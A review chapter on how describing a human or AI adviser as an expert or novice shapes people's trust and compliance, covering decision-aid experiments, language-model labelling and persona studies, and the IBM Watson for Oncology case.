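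The chapter and the journal article probably describe the same experiment, since they share a task, a manipulation and an almost identically worded result. Research on this task has appeared in overlapping reports before. *In Automation We Trust?*, *Differences in trust between human and automated decision aids* (2016) and *Leading the Convoy* all report a sample of 126 people. The article's abstract gives no sample size, so the match is not certain, but it is safer to count the two pedigree reports as one finding than as a finding and its replication. That finding is based on two conflicting decisions per person, or about 400 choices in all.

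In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both, so those who rejected the machine's advice did not necessarily follow the person's.

### An experienced colleague, an AI and older software

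Giving each participant only one adviser removes direct competition between human and machine advisers. Researchers who used this design found lower trust in AI-based advisers than in human ones, a pattern that Rieger, Manzey and colleagues call the imperfect automation schema (*Imperfect Automation Schema*). This is almost the reverse of the perfect automation schema, under which people should initially expect more of the machine.

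Three online experiments in 2020 and 2021 had a total of 823 people in their final samples. Each person made ten decisions with the help of an AI, an older kind of decision support system or a human colleague. Participants assessed loan applications in one experiment, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray image was bright enough to be possibly malignant in another, and estimated how much of a chemical container's contents was reactive in the third.

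The experimenters told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable and that such advisers were in wide use. The rest of the description depended on the adviser:

| Adviser | Description |
|---|---|
| Human colleague | Considerable experience with many previous cases, and knows which factors deserve attention |
| AI | Innovative technology that uses deep neural networks and learned parameters |
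| Decision support system | Well-established system with predefined parameters and a fixed algorithm |

After the ten decisions, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100. They trusted the colleague most in all three tasks:

| Task | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

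The researchers had expected the machines to do better, particularly in the two image tasks, which seem well suited to automated analysis. They first suspected that people wanted human advice because the loan and X-ray cases included personal details about an applicant or patient, but the gap remained in the chemical task, which had none.

The ratings probably overstate how much the preference matters in practice. In the loan experiment, people said they trusted the colleague more than the machines, but the type of adviser had no clear effect on how far their decisions departed from the recommendations or on how reliable they thought the adviser was.

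In the loan task, participants agreed much more strongly that the colleague took responsibility for its actions (5.1 on a seven-point scale) than that the AI did (3.7). This difference may have affected their trust ratings, because people may trust a person who can be held responsible for a bad loan more than a program with the same record.

The descriptions of the two advisers also weren't equivalent. Both made the same claim about reliability, but only the colleague's mentioned experience and good judgement. The AI's description explained how it worked and called it innovative, but didn't call it an expert. The researchers note that their human adviser was a subject-matter expert, unlike the people in some earlier studies. The experiments therefore show that people trust an expert colleague more than a machine with a fairly neutral description, but they don't show that people would trust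 the colleague more than an equally expert machine.

The comparison between the AI and the older system comes closer to varying a machine's pedigree. The researchers thought people might see an AI as more of an expert because it can learn, but they trusted the two about equally. Two opposing effects may have cancelled out, since the older system had the advantage of being "well-established", like Madhavan's "tried and true" expert machines.

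Participants were also asked whether they would want each adviser to be their only judge. In the loan task, they were more willing to be judged by the AI (3.7 out of 7) or the decision support system (3.9) than by a human (2.8). A general dislike of machines would not produce this reversal. The researchers suggest that people want objectivity and consistency when their own application is at stake. But every average was below the middle of the scale, so participants were not keen to be judged by any single adviser.

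### Forgiveness after a failure

To test whether people forgive a person more readily than a machine, the experimenters gave half the participants an obviously wrong recommendation on the seventh trial. The other half received only correct recommendations. In the loan task, the wrong recommendation was to give a full loan to someone with no job and large debts.

The failure lowered perceived reliability in all three experiments. It also lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical tasks, but in the loan task the difference narrowly missed significance (77.7 with a failure, 81.5 without). The researchers found no reliable evidence that the failure lowered ratings of the machines more than ratings of the colleague.

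However, the loan experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about nine points either way when comparing the failure's effect on two advisers, and the average effect was only four points. The same result in three tasks makes a large difference unlikely, but smaller ones are still possible.

The researchers also excluded 77 people, about one in six of those who saw a failure, who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. If people were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from one kind of adviser, the exclusion would have removed some of the evidence of that difference.

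One failure in ten trials also gives people little reason to think a claim of more than 90% reliability is false. Madhavan reported a drop in compliance with the expert machine, relative to the expert person, but this drop might appear only after many more errors, or only when people have read that the machine is an expert.

In a 2024 experiment with a simulated X-ray task, Rieger and colleagues gave each participant advice from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the AI less than the expert but more than the novice, and they were about equally forgiving of all three after a failure. Rieger and colleagues describe trust as falling after the failure, then recovering slowly as the adviser gives correct recommendations. Trust in the AI stays below trust in human experts throughout.

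This experiment compared an AI that had no expert or novice label with two people who did, so it provides only indirect evidence about how an expert label affects reactions to a machine's errors.

The two human advisers differed in claimed expertise. If high expectations always made errors more damaging, the expert should have lost more trust than the novice. Forgiveness did not differ between them, which counts somewhat against that idea. But people may expect occasional mistakes from a human expert and not from an expert machine, as the perfect automation schema implies.

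### A trainee tutor and an unfinished AI

Describing both advisers as novices should remove the advantage that an expert person has over an unlabelled machine. In *Fallible feedback*, Thomas and Duran (2023) asked 477 people to judge the accuracy of feedback on samples of writing. The feedback supposedly came either from human tutors in training or from an AI tutor under development. The experimenters had classified each comment beforehand as accurate, inaccurate or ambiguous.

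Participants were more likely to judge identical feedback as inaccurate when it supposedly came from an AI described as unfinished than when it supposedly came from a person who was still learning. They were also more confident in those judgements.

This may be a difference in response bias rather than in people's ability to recognise bad feedback. Suppose people reject 20% of accurate comments and 60% of inaccurate ones from a human tutor, but 30% and 70% from an AI. They would reject more of the AI's inaccurate comments, but also more of its accurate ones. An overall tendency to rate the AI as less accurate is compatible with this pattern. Rejecting more comments would help people only if enough of the feedback were wrong.

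The two labels may also imply different levels of ability. A tutor in training has usually had some education and may have a supervisor, whereas software under development might not work properly yet. People who rate the trainee's feedback as more accurate could be responding to these differences rather than to the trainee being human.

The experiment also does not show whether the modest descriptions reduced people's scepticism towards the AI. Testing this would require a second pair of tutors, such as an experienced human and an established AI. A wider gap between those two would mean that the novice labels had helped the AI, even though it still came second.

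The result is the opposite of what Madhavan found in luggage screening, where people depended more on the novice machine than on the novice person. People may think machines are better suited to finding a knife in an image than to commenting on an essay, although neither experiment tested this. The tasks also differed, because luggage screeners used the advice to make their own decisions, while the people reading feedback only assessed whether it was right.

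### Reversing the preference by changing the descriptions

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, tested whether descriptions alone could reverse a preference for machines over people. Participants answered questions with a number from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as how long a line was, and others concerned creativity, such as how many of 100 people would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw an adviser's answer and could revise their own.

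The program generated all the advice in the same way, by taking the participant's first answer and adding or subtracting a random number between 6 and 9. Like Logg and colleagues, Hou and Jung measured how far people moved towards the advice, on a scale where 0 means that someone ignored it and 1 means that they adopted it fully.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with new participants and new descriptions the second time. The "online workers" in the table, like the participants, did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

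| | Human adviser | Machine adviser | Human's influence | Machine's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (47 people) | An online worker who had scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment | An AI that had scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 2 (36 people) | A group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity | An algorithm that combined several online workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

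The effect is clear but modest. In Experiment 1, someone who first answered 50 and received advice of 58 would move to about 54.6 if the advice came from the AI and 53.6 if it came from the online worker.

Hou and Jung changed both descriptions at once, so their results don't show how much of the reversal came from making the human sound more expert and how much from making the machine sound less expert. Each participant also used both kinds of adviser, so the algorithm could have looked worse by comparison with a group of experts.

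The experts' stated experience was in art and creativity, yet their advantage over the algorithm was clearest on the analytical questions. People may have treated "expert" as a general sign of competence, regardless of field. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two kinds of question was not significant in the more robust of Hou and Jung's two analyses.

Hou and Jung attribute the reversal to "expert power", the influence people have because they seem more knowledgeable or competent than others. Participants rated the AI higher on expert power than the online worker, and the group of experts higher than the algorithm. Once Hou and Jung controlled for these ratings, whether the adviser was human or a machine no longer predicted its influence.

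This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants rated each adviser after answering three questions with its help. Some may have judged an adviser competent because they had just followed its advice.

### Six advisers and nine possible conclusions

In a third experiment, Hou and Jung gave each of 129 people one of three human advisers and one of three machines. They reused the four earlier advisers and added a "computer" and a "person", each "randomly picked from a previous experiment". The table shows the machine's influence minus the human's, so a positive number means the machine had more.

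| | Experts (0.69) | Random person (0.44) | Online worker (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (0.61) | −0.08 | +0.17* | +0.20* |
| Computer (0.56) | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Algorithm (0.51) | −0.18* | +0.07 | +0.10 |

An asterisk marks a difference that would have been significant in an experiment with only those two advisers. A researcher who compared only the AI with the online worker would have reported that people prefer machines, while one who compared only the algorithm with the experts would have reported that they prefer human advisers. Across all six advisers, machines and people had about the same influence (0.56 and 0.52).

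None of the differences between a human and a machine remained significant after Hou and Jung corrected for the number of comparisons. The only reliable differences were that the human experts had more influence than either the online worker or the random person. The table is therefore better evidence that the choice of advisers can change a study's conclusion than it is of a difference between any particular pair.

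The human advisers' influence varied by 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the machines. Claims of expertise may increase a machine's influence less than a person's, but the claims about the machines were also weaker. No participant read that leading specialists had built the AI or that professionals relied on it, so the experiment had no machine equivalent of the group of experts.

Hou and Jung's results come from only 212 of the 648 people they recruited across the three experiments. They excluded the rest mainly for failing attention checks or moving the slider in ways that made no sense as a response to advice. They expected this from a pilot study and set the exclusion rules before collecting data. The advice was also always close to what participants already thought, and participants did not find out whether it was wrong, so the experiments did not test reactions to error.

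### How an unequal comparison can look like a dislike of machines

Hou and Jung also looked at how earlier experiments had described their advisers. Experiments that found a preference for people had often compared "a physician" or "a very well qualified person" with "a computer program" or "an algorithm". Those that found a preference for machines had mostly used ordinary people, such as other participants, as the human advisers. Dijkstra and colleagues' 1998 experiment, which compared an expert system with an unspecified human, also belongs in this second group.

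A simple equation shows the problem. Suppose that trust in an adviser depends on its source and on how much expertise people think it has:

*T*(human) − *T*(machine) = source effect + [*E*(human) − *E*(machine)]

An experiment measures only the left-hand side, so comparing a human expert with an unlabelled machine cannot separate the two terms on the right.

Rieger and colleagues added a human novice in 2024, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the experimenters still don't know how much expertise people attribute to the unlabelled AI. Suppose average trust is 80 for the human expert, 70 for the AI and 55 for the human novice. These figures are invented, but they follow the order that Rieger and colleagues found.

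| Expertise people attribute to the AI | Trust in a person with that expertise | Source effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert | 80 | 10 points in favour of people |
| Between the expert and the novice | 70 | None |
| Same as the novice | 55 | 15 points in favour of machines |

The same data could reflect a dislike of machines, a liking for them, or indifference. Madhavan and Wiegmann avoided much of this ambiguity by giving human and machine advisers the same labels.

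Unequal descriptions probably don't explain every preference for human advice. In a study by Önkal and colleagues, listed by Hou and Jung, people preferred a financial expert to a statistical model even though both were described as good at predicting stock prices. In the convoy experiment, people also favoured the human when both advisers had a high pedigree. But the human in each case may have had other advantages, such as the title of expert or the officer's separate information.

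A large enough difference in stated accuracy can reverse a preference for humans over machines. According to Hou and Jung, Bigman and Gray found that people preferred humans to machines for moral decisions in most of their nine studies. The exception was a study that described a medical system with a 95% success rate and a doctor with a 75% success rate.

Using the same words for both advisers does not guarantee a fair comparison. In Hou and Jung's third experiment, the AI and the online worker were both described as having "scored higher than most of the participants" in earlier research, but people gave the AI 16.5 points for expert power and the worker 14.0. Hou and Jung note that even a word such as "training" can mean something different for a person and an algorithm. Experimenters could ask a separate group to rate how much expertise each description implies, much as Mayer and colleagues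 did with expected performance, and then pair human and machine descriptions with similar ratings.

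## Experiments that present language models as experts

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. People mostly use language models through chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same chatbot will answer questions about medicine, law or cooking, so users have little besides its description to help them judge what it is good at. Some experimenters have varied that description, but most measured only people's first reactions to an answer.

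### Labels, instructions and specialist training

"Expert framing" can mean any of these:

| Type of framing | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A label that the user reads | "This answer comes from an AI trained on medical data" | The user's beliefs |
| An instruction to the model | "You are an experienced cardiologist" | The text the model produces |
| Specialist training | Extra training on clinicians' corrections | The model, and therefore its text |

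An experiment isolates the effect of presenting a model as an expert only if it varies the label alone and shows every participant the same output. If patients follow advice from a clinician-trained model more often than advice from a general chatbot, the advice may have been better. Instructing a model to act as a cardiologist causes the same problem because it changes the answer, and the user may never see the instruction.

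### One message under different labels

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, made the most direct comparison. They showed 199 people in the UK conversations between fictional characters that included short arguments written by GPT-4, such as a case for taking an invented stomach medicine. Some participants read that the argument was "AI-generated", and others that it came from "an AI that has been explicitly trained on medical data", with matching versions for finance and politics. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the character was to be persuaded.

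| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 50 people per label, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The small advantage for the expert label in health is also misleading. Some participants read an argument based on statistics and others read a story about one patient, and the statistics were more persuasive. The plain AI label scored higher than the expert label with the statistics (73.7 against 66.6) and slightly higher with the story (47.9 against 46.9). It scored lower overall only because a smaller share of its group read the statistics, about 31% compared with 53% in the expert group, judging by the published averages. With an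 equal mix of statistics and stories in both groups, the plain label would have scored about four points higher.

In a pilot study, people had rated the expert sources as more reliable than the others. They evidently understood the claim of expertise, but it did not reliably change how persuasive they thought the argument would be.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in July 2025 with 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional patient received advice about cholesterol, chest discomfort or egg freezing. The adviser was a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse". The researchers described the AI nurse as a custom-trained system designed to simulate a health professional using medical data, and ChatGPT as a general-purpose system that was not built for clinical use.

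| Measure | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow the advice (1 to 4) | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest-discomfort scenarios. None of the differences was significant, and the sample was large enough that the specialist label probably had no useful advantage. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in credibility runs from −0.21 to 0.05. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because the survey excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source.

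The ChatGPT name is a more serious problem. Many participants would have known the brand, while the AI nurse was new to them, so familiarity could have cancelled out a benefit from specialisation. Landrum and colleagues also suggest that people may already think general-purpose AI is competent in most fields, including health. Describing the same invented chatbot as general-purpose in one condition and specialised in the other would remove the effect of the brand.

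The content of the advice affected its credibility ratings more than which AI it came from. All of the advice was accurate, but some was counterintuitive, such as advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Participants rated the counterintuitive advice 0.34 points less credible on average, and 0.48 points less credible in the chest-discomfort scenario. Landrum cautioned that the experiment did not test whether people can tell when medical advice is wrong (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*).

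In an exploratory analysis, people who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but their scepticism was not reliably related to their ratings of ChatGPT. If this pattern is replicated, a specialist label could attract some users and put off others without changing the average rating.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the label "expert AI model" in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support was only 0.1 points higher with the expert AI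 label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

That comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because no one saw a label saying that an ordinary AI had written the message. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The expert AI label therefore changed many people's beliefs about whether the author was an AI, as well as about the author's expertise, and a dislike of AI could have offset any benefit from the word "expert". The researchers had also asked the model to use evidence and expert endorsement in its arguments, so the messages may have sounded authoritative even without a label.

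In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), 17 of 25 people were reluctant to trust ChatGPT with a medical diagnosis. Only two, one of whom said "maybe", mentioned that they might trust it more if it had specific medical training.

### Descriptions read before using a model

People can judge a finished message for themselves, so a description of the model may matter more before they have seen any output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* with 162 people, who each read a page about a language model and then used one for three tasks. The page gave the model's name and release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with related models.

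A third of participants used the model that the page described. Another third, the "oversold" group, used a weaker model than the one described, such as GPT-3.5 presented as GPT-5. The "undersold" group used a stronger model than the one described.

Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the ratings were 4.21 and 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. These initial effects are clear, but they are partly reactions to stated performance because the page included scores for the model's ability.

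After the three tasks, ratings had fallen in the oversold group and risen in the undersold group, but the oversold group's ratings were still higher.

The groups also used different models. Two-thirds of the oversold group had one of the weakest models and the rest had a middling one, while two-thirds of the undersold group had one of the strongest. Some of the narrowing could therefore reflect real differences in quality. In an analysis that controlled for model strength, ratings still fell more when the page's claims were more exaggerated, as ordinary learning would predict.

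The measure closest to compliance came from a task in which participants made up funny phrases from sets of initials. The oversold group's entries were closer to the model's wording, with an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 in the undersold group. The oversold group may have deferred more because they thought their model was advanced. But the two groups also used different models, and someone with a poor model may give up and submit whatever it produces.

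The description had no reliable effect on the quality of the finished work, although better models produced better results. Morabito and colleagues point out that trust has a more direct effect in advice experiments, where accepting or rejecting a recommendation determines the final answer. A person writing a message with a chatbot can have a low opinion of the chatbot and still receive a good draft.

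Their experiment also shows why it is hard to hold a model's output constant in a live chat. People with different expectations may write different requests, and the same model will then give them different answers. Fixed transcripts avoid this and so isolate the effect of the label, but they are less realistic because participants can't ask follow-up questions or challenge a doubtful claim.

A label can lower people's opinions of a model without mentioning expertise. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people choose between a large language model and a smaller, energy-efficient one. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied and thought its quality was lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. Because participants chose their own model, the two groups may have differed from the start.

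### Telling the model to act as an expert

Developers and users often begin a request with an expert persona, such as "You are an expert in mathematics", hoping to improve the answer. The evidence that this works is mixed.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the least harmful expert persona, which means about one-eighth more wrong answers. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended conversations, long expert personas helped in five of eight categories, including writing, reasoning and extracting information from text.

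Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues reported somewhat more positive results in *Principled Personas* (2025). Across nine models and 27 tasks, expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could reduce performance by almost 30 percentage points. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who found small and unpredictable effects of personas on multiple-choice accuracy.

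The type of task explains some of the disagreement. A persona can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can change what an answer covers and how it is organised. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions and found that expert roles added depth of expertise but reduced clarity. The roles helped most with requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology.

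An expert persona can make an answer sound more like a specialist's without making it more accurate. If an experimenter used a persona to write the "expert" answers and a plain request to write the "novice" ones, readers might prefer the expert answers for their extra detail. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content, the experimenter would need to show both kinds of answer with and without an expert label.

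### How a chat differs from a yes-or-no aid

A luggage scanner gives one result for each bag, but a chatbot's answer about chest pain might include a likely cause, a suggested medicine and advice on when to call an ambulance. The user could accept the cause, ignore the suggested medicine and not notice that the answer left out an important symptom.

Compliance and reliance are hard to define for language models. When a chatbot's answer leaves out a symptom, the omission is similar to a scanner's miss, but the chatbot hasn't signalled that nothing is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research on reliance has used older kinds of AI, such as specialised classifiers. Researchers can still use a simple measure if they ask questions with fixed options. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does this and counts how often people choose the same answer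 as the chatbot, which is a broader measure than compliance.

Writing style can also suggest expertise. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which 285 people read advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the researchers kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same in all three styles. They labelled the source correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

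People rated the planner's style above the AI's even with no label. The researchers tested whether correct or incorrect labels changed this advantage on each of ten measures. Only one of the 20 results was significant, about what chance alone would produce. A novice or expert label may therefore have little effect on an answer that reads like a professional's.

Explanations and citations can have a similar influence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving their decisions, and citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. Access to sources can help people detect wrong answers, but only if they read the sources.

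In a small experiment at Aalborg University, 24 people generally rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible. But some became suspicious when the chatbot sounded too confident, particularly if it could not support its answers, and others thought an admission of uncertainty seemed honest.

These signals matter because people often act on how competent a chatbot seems. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, then discussed it with a chatbot. In each version of the experiment, between 38% and 44% switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted rejection.

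### Reactions after a discovered error

None of these experiments gave people the same answers under expert and novice labels, revealed an error, and then measured whether they followed the next answer. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether an expert label makes people more or less willing to rely on a language model after it makes an error. Landrum and colleagues used only accurate advice. Morabito and colleagues let people find the model's weaknesses, so participants did not all see the same mistake.

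In the pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a handful of people completed computer-security tasks with an unlabelled chatbot that gave some bad advice. One participant stopped trusting the chatbot altogether. But the pilot also found that people may follow advice they doubt, and one participant who accepted inaccurate advice about antivirus software said they were not an expert and liked getting a straight answer. With so few people and no labels, the pilot can't show which reaction is more common or whether a claim of expertise would change it.

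Many chat experiments could not measure reactions to error because participants learned the right answers too late. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answers only at the end, along with a warning that the adviser might have been told to mislead them. This delay is fairly realistic, since people who ask a chatbot for advice may never find out that it was wrong. However, it means that continued trust in such an experiment does not show that participants forgave the adviser's errors.

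A proper test could tell half the participants that the model is a professional-grade specialist and the other half that it is an early version for beginners. Everyone would then receive the same fixed answers, including a mistake that the experimenter reveals, followed by a mixture of good and bad advice. It would also help to vary whether the mistake falls within the claimed speciality, because a medical model's error about tax law may be weak evidence about the quality of its medical advice.

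### An accurate expert description for one kind of task

Describing a language model as an expert can also be accurate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and computer code, on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one of the problems in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without hints, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

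Telling a physicist that this agent is an expert at such calculations would give them useful information. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, but even allowing for chance, 49 correct answers out of 50 suggest a success rate of at least about 90% on similar problems. The description would not fit every AI agent, since the other four scored between 42% and 92% on the same problems with the same internet access.

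The experiment also shows how hard it can be to recognise an expert's mistake. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they checked with the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors. In these cases, a user who lost trust in the agent because it disagreed with a human expert would have been mistaken.

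But "expert at theoretical physics" would be too broad, because the problems had definite answers and physicists could solve them by adapting known methods. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related problem when the original one proves too hard, and tend to propose new problems that focus on uninteresting details. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions.

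Even a closely related task can require something that the score doesn't measure. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can derive published results in theoretical physics and extend them to changed conditions, and it notes that a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. A correct number may be enough for a physicist who needs only the result, but one who plans to build on the derivation needs to check the steps.

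Users may adjust their trust to the task to some extent. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with specific information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The specific information generally made people less comfortable relying on a model instead of a conventional search, but the effect varied in size across five kinds of health task. The experiment tested warnings, so it is still unclear whether the effect of a claim of expertise would vary as much by task.

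If users apply a true description too broadly, errors elsewhere could discredit it. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on physics calculations and 70% of the time on everything else, and one in five of a user's questions is a physics calculation. The model will be right about 76% of the time overall, so a user who expected 98% on every question would see about 24 errors in 100 answers instead of two. They might decide the model was never an expert and stop using it for the calculations it does well.

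## Deployed systems introduced as experts

IBM promoted a cancer-treatment program to hospitals as trained by a famous cancer centre, and OpenAI compared its GPT-5 language model to an expert with a PhD when it launched the model. Both companies then faced criticism for errors that seemed inconsistent with these descriptions. The cases show how companies advertise a system's credentials outside the laboratory and which errors people hold against a supposed expert. But in neither case did a comparison group of hospitals or users receive the same system with a more modest description, so the cases can't show whether people would have used it more or less.

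### How IBM presented Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer system became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM then worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, on Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual patients.

Early publicity described Watson's training as if it were a young doctor's. Fitzgerald (2012), in *IBM, NYC hospital training Watson supercomputer in cancer*, reported that Watson's medical training would continue with a "residency" at Memorial Sloan Kettering. In the hospital's own announcement, IBM's chief medical scientist called it "the ideal partner". When Jupiter Medical Center in Florida adopted the program, the announcement in South Florida Hospital News attached the hospital's name to the program's, calling it "Watson for Oncology trained by Memorial Sloan Kettering". IBM (2017)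 was more modest about the program's role in a press release, describing the technology as helping physicians "augment their own experience and expertise".

Watson was trained by the experts credited with training it. The medical news site STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and others for an investigation that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT found that a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering determined what Watson recommended, sometimes on thin evidence. Watson searched medical journals only for studies to display alongside the recommendation.

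Some customers had a grander idea of the system. A senior cancer doctor at Jupiter told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group thought the database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. Spain could check that participants remembered a short description correctly, but these customers had formed their impressions from years of advertising, sales talk and news coverage, so a researcher can't infer what they believed from the company's statements alone.

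### Agreement with local doctors

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often its advice matched the decisions of a hospital's own specialists. The program sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies covering 2,463 patients. It counted a match with either of the first two categories as agreement, so doctors could agree with Watson while choosing a treatment it had listed only "for consideration".

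Agreement varied by country and type of cancer:

| Country | Agreement |
|---|---|
| India | 81% for colon cancer, 93% for breast and rectal cancer, 96% for lung cancer |
| Thailand | 81% of past cases overall, from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer |
| China (250 colorectal patients in Shanghai) | 91% overall, but 72% for stage II rectal cancer |
| Denmark (one hospital) | About 33% |

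The Indian and Thai figures come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Shanghai figures from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The Danish study was unpublished and may have counted agreement differently. The high figures also call for some caution because, when STAT investigated, all but one of the available studies had IBM staff among their authors, came from a paying customer, or both. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, a later Thai study by Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), also had IBM employees among its authors.

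None of these figures measures compliance. If Watson and a hospital's doctors independently choose the same treatment for 93 of 100 patients, only the other seven cases can show whether the doctors would switch to Watson's choice. At the Danish hospital, about 67 of 100 cases could have shown this.

Disagreement with Watson's recommendations does not necessarily indicate an error. In one Chinese review, economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

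### Faulty recommendations and what users did

In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson. According to Fortune (2018), the report attributed the problems to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and no patients came to harm. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) notes that IBM had said the recommendations were based on data from real patients. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date. The examples can't establish how often Watson was wrong.

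Users had already noticed problems. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had spread there, and the study Watson displayed to support its advice was of such patients.

A specialist could easily recognise this mismatch, but Kang did not reject the program. He said it was at the "toddler stage" and that doctors should help it grow. In effect, he excused the errors of a system introduced as an expert by treating it as a novice. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands said that hospitals there had not signed up because Watson depended too much on the preferences of a few American doctors. In the laboratory experiments, an expert label was always meant to count in the aid's favour,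 but specialists with their own guidelines may regard another hospital's expertise as a bias.

What hospitals did with the advice varied enormously:

- The Danish hospital dropped the project after finding the low rate of agreement.
- Oncologists at Jupiter kept using Watson. One said that it told him nothing new about a lung cancer patient, but that the articles it supplied made him more confident in the treatment.
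- Some doctors at a Bangkok hospital saw little point in adding their own guidelines to Watson only to have it repeat them.
- At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

The Mongolian figure may be too high, since it comes from a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Still, the Elaboration Likelihood Model would predict high compliance among people who can't easily judge the advice. Complying could also be sensible, since generalists with little cancer training had good reason to expect Watson to be right more often than they were. But doctors who follow nearly every recommendation will also follow most of the bad ones.

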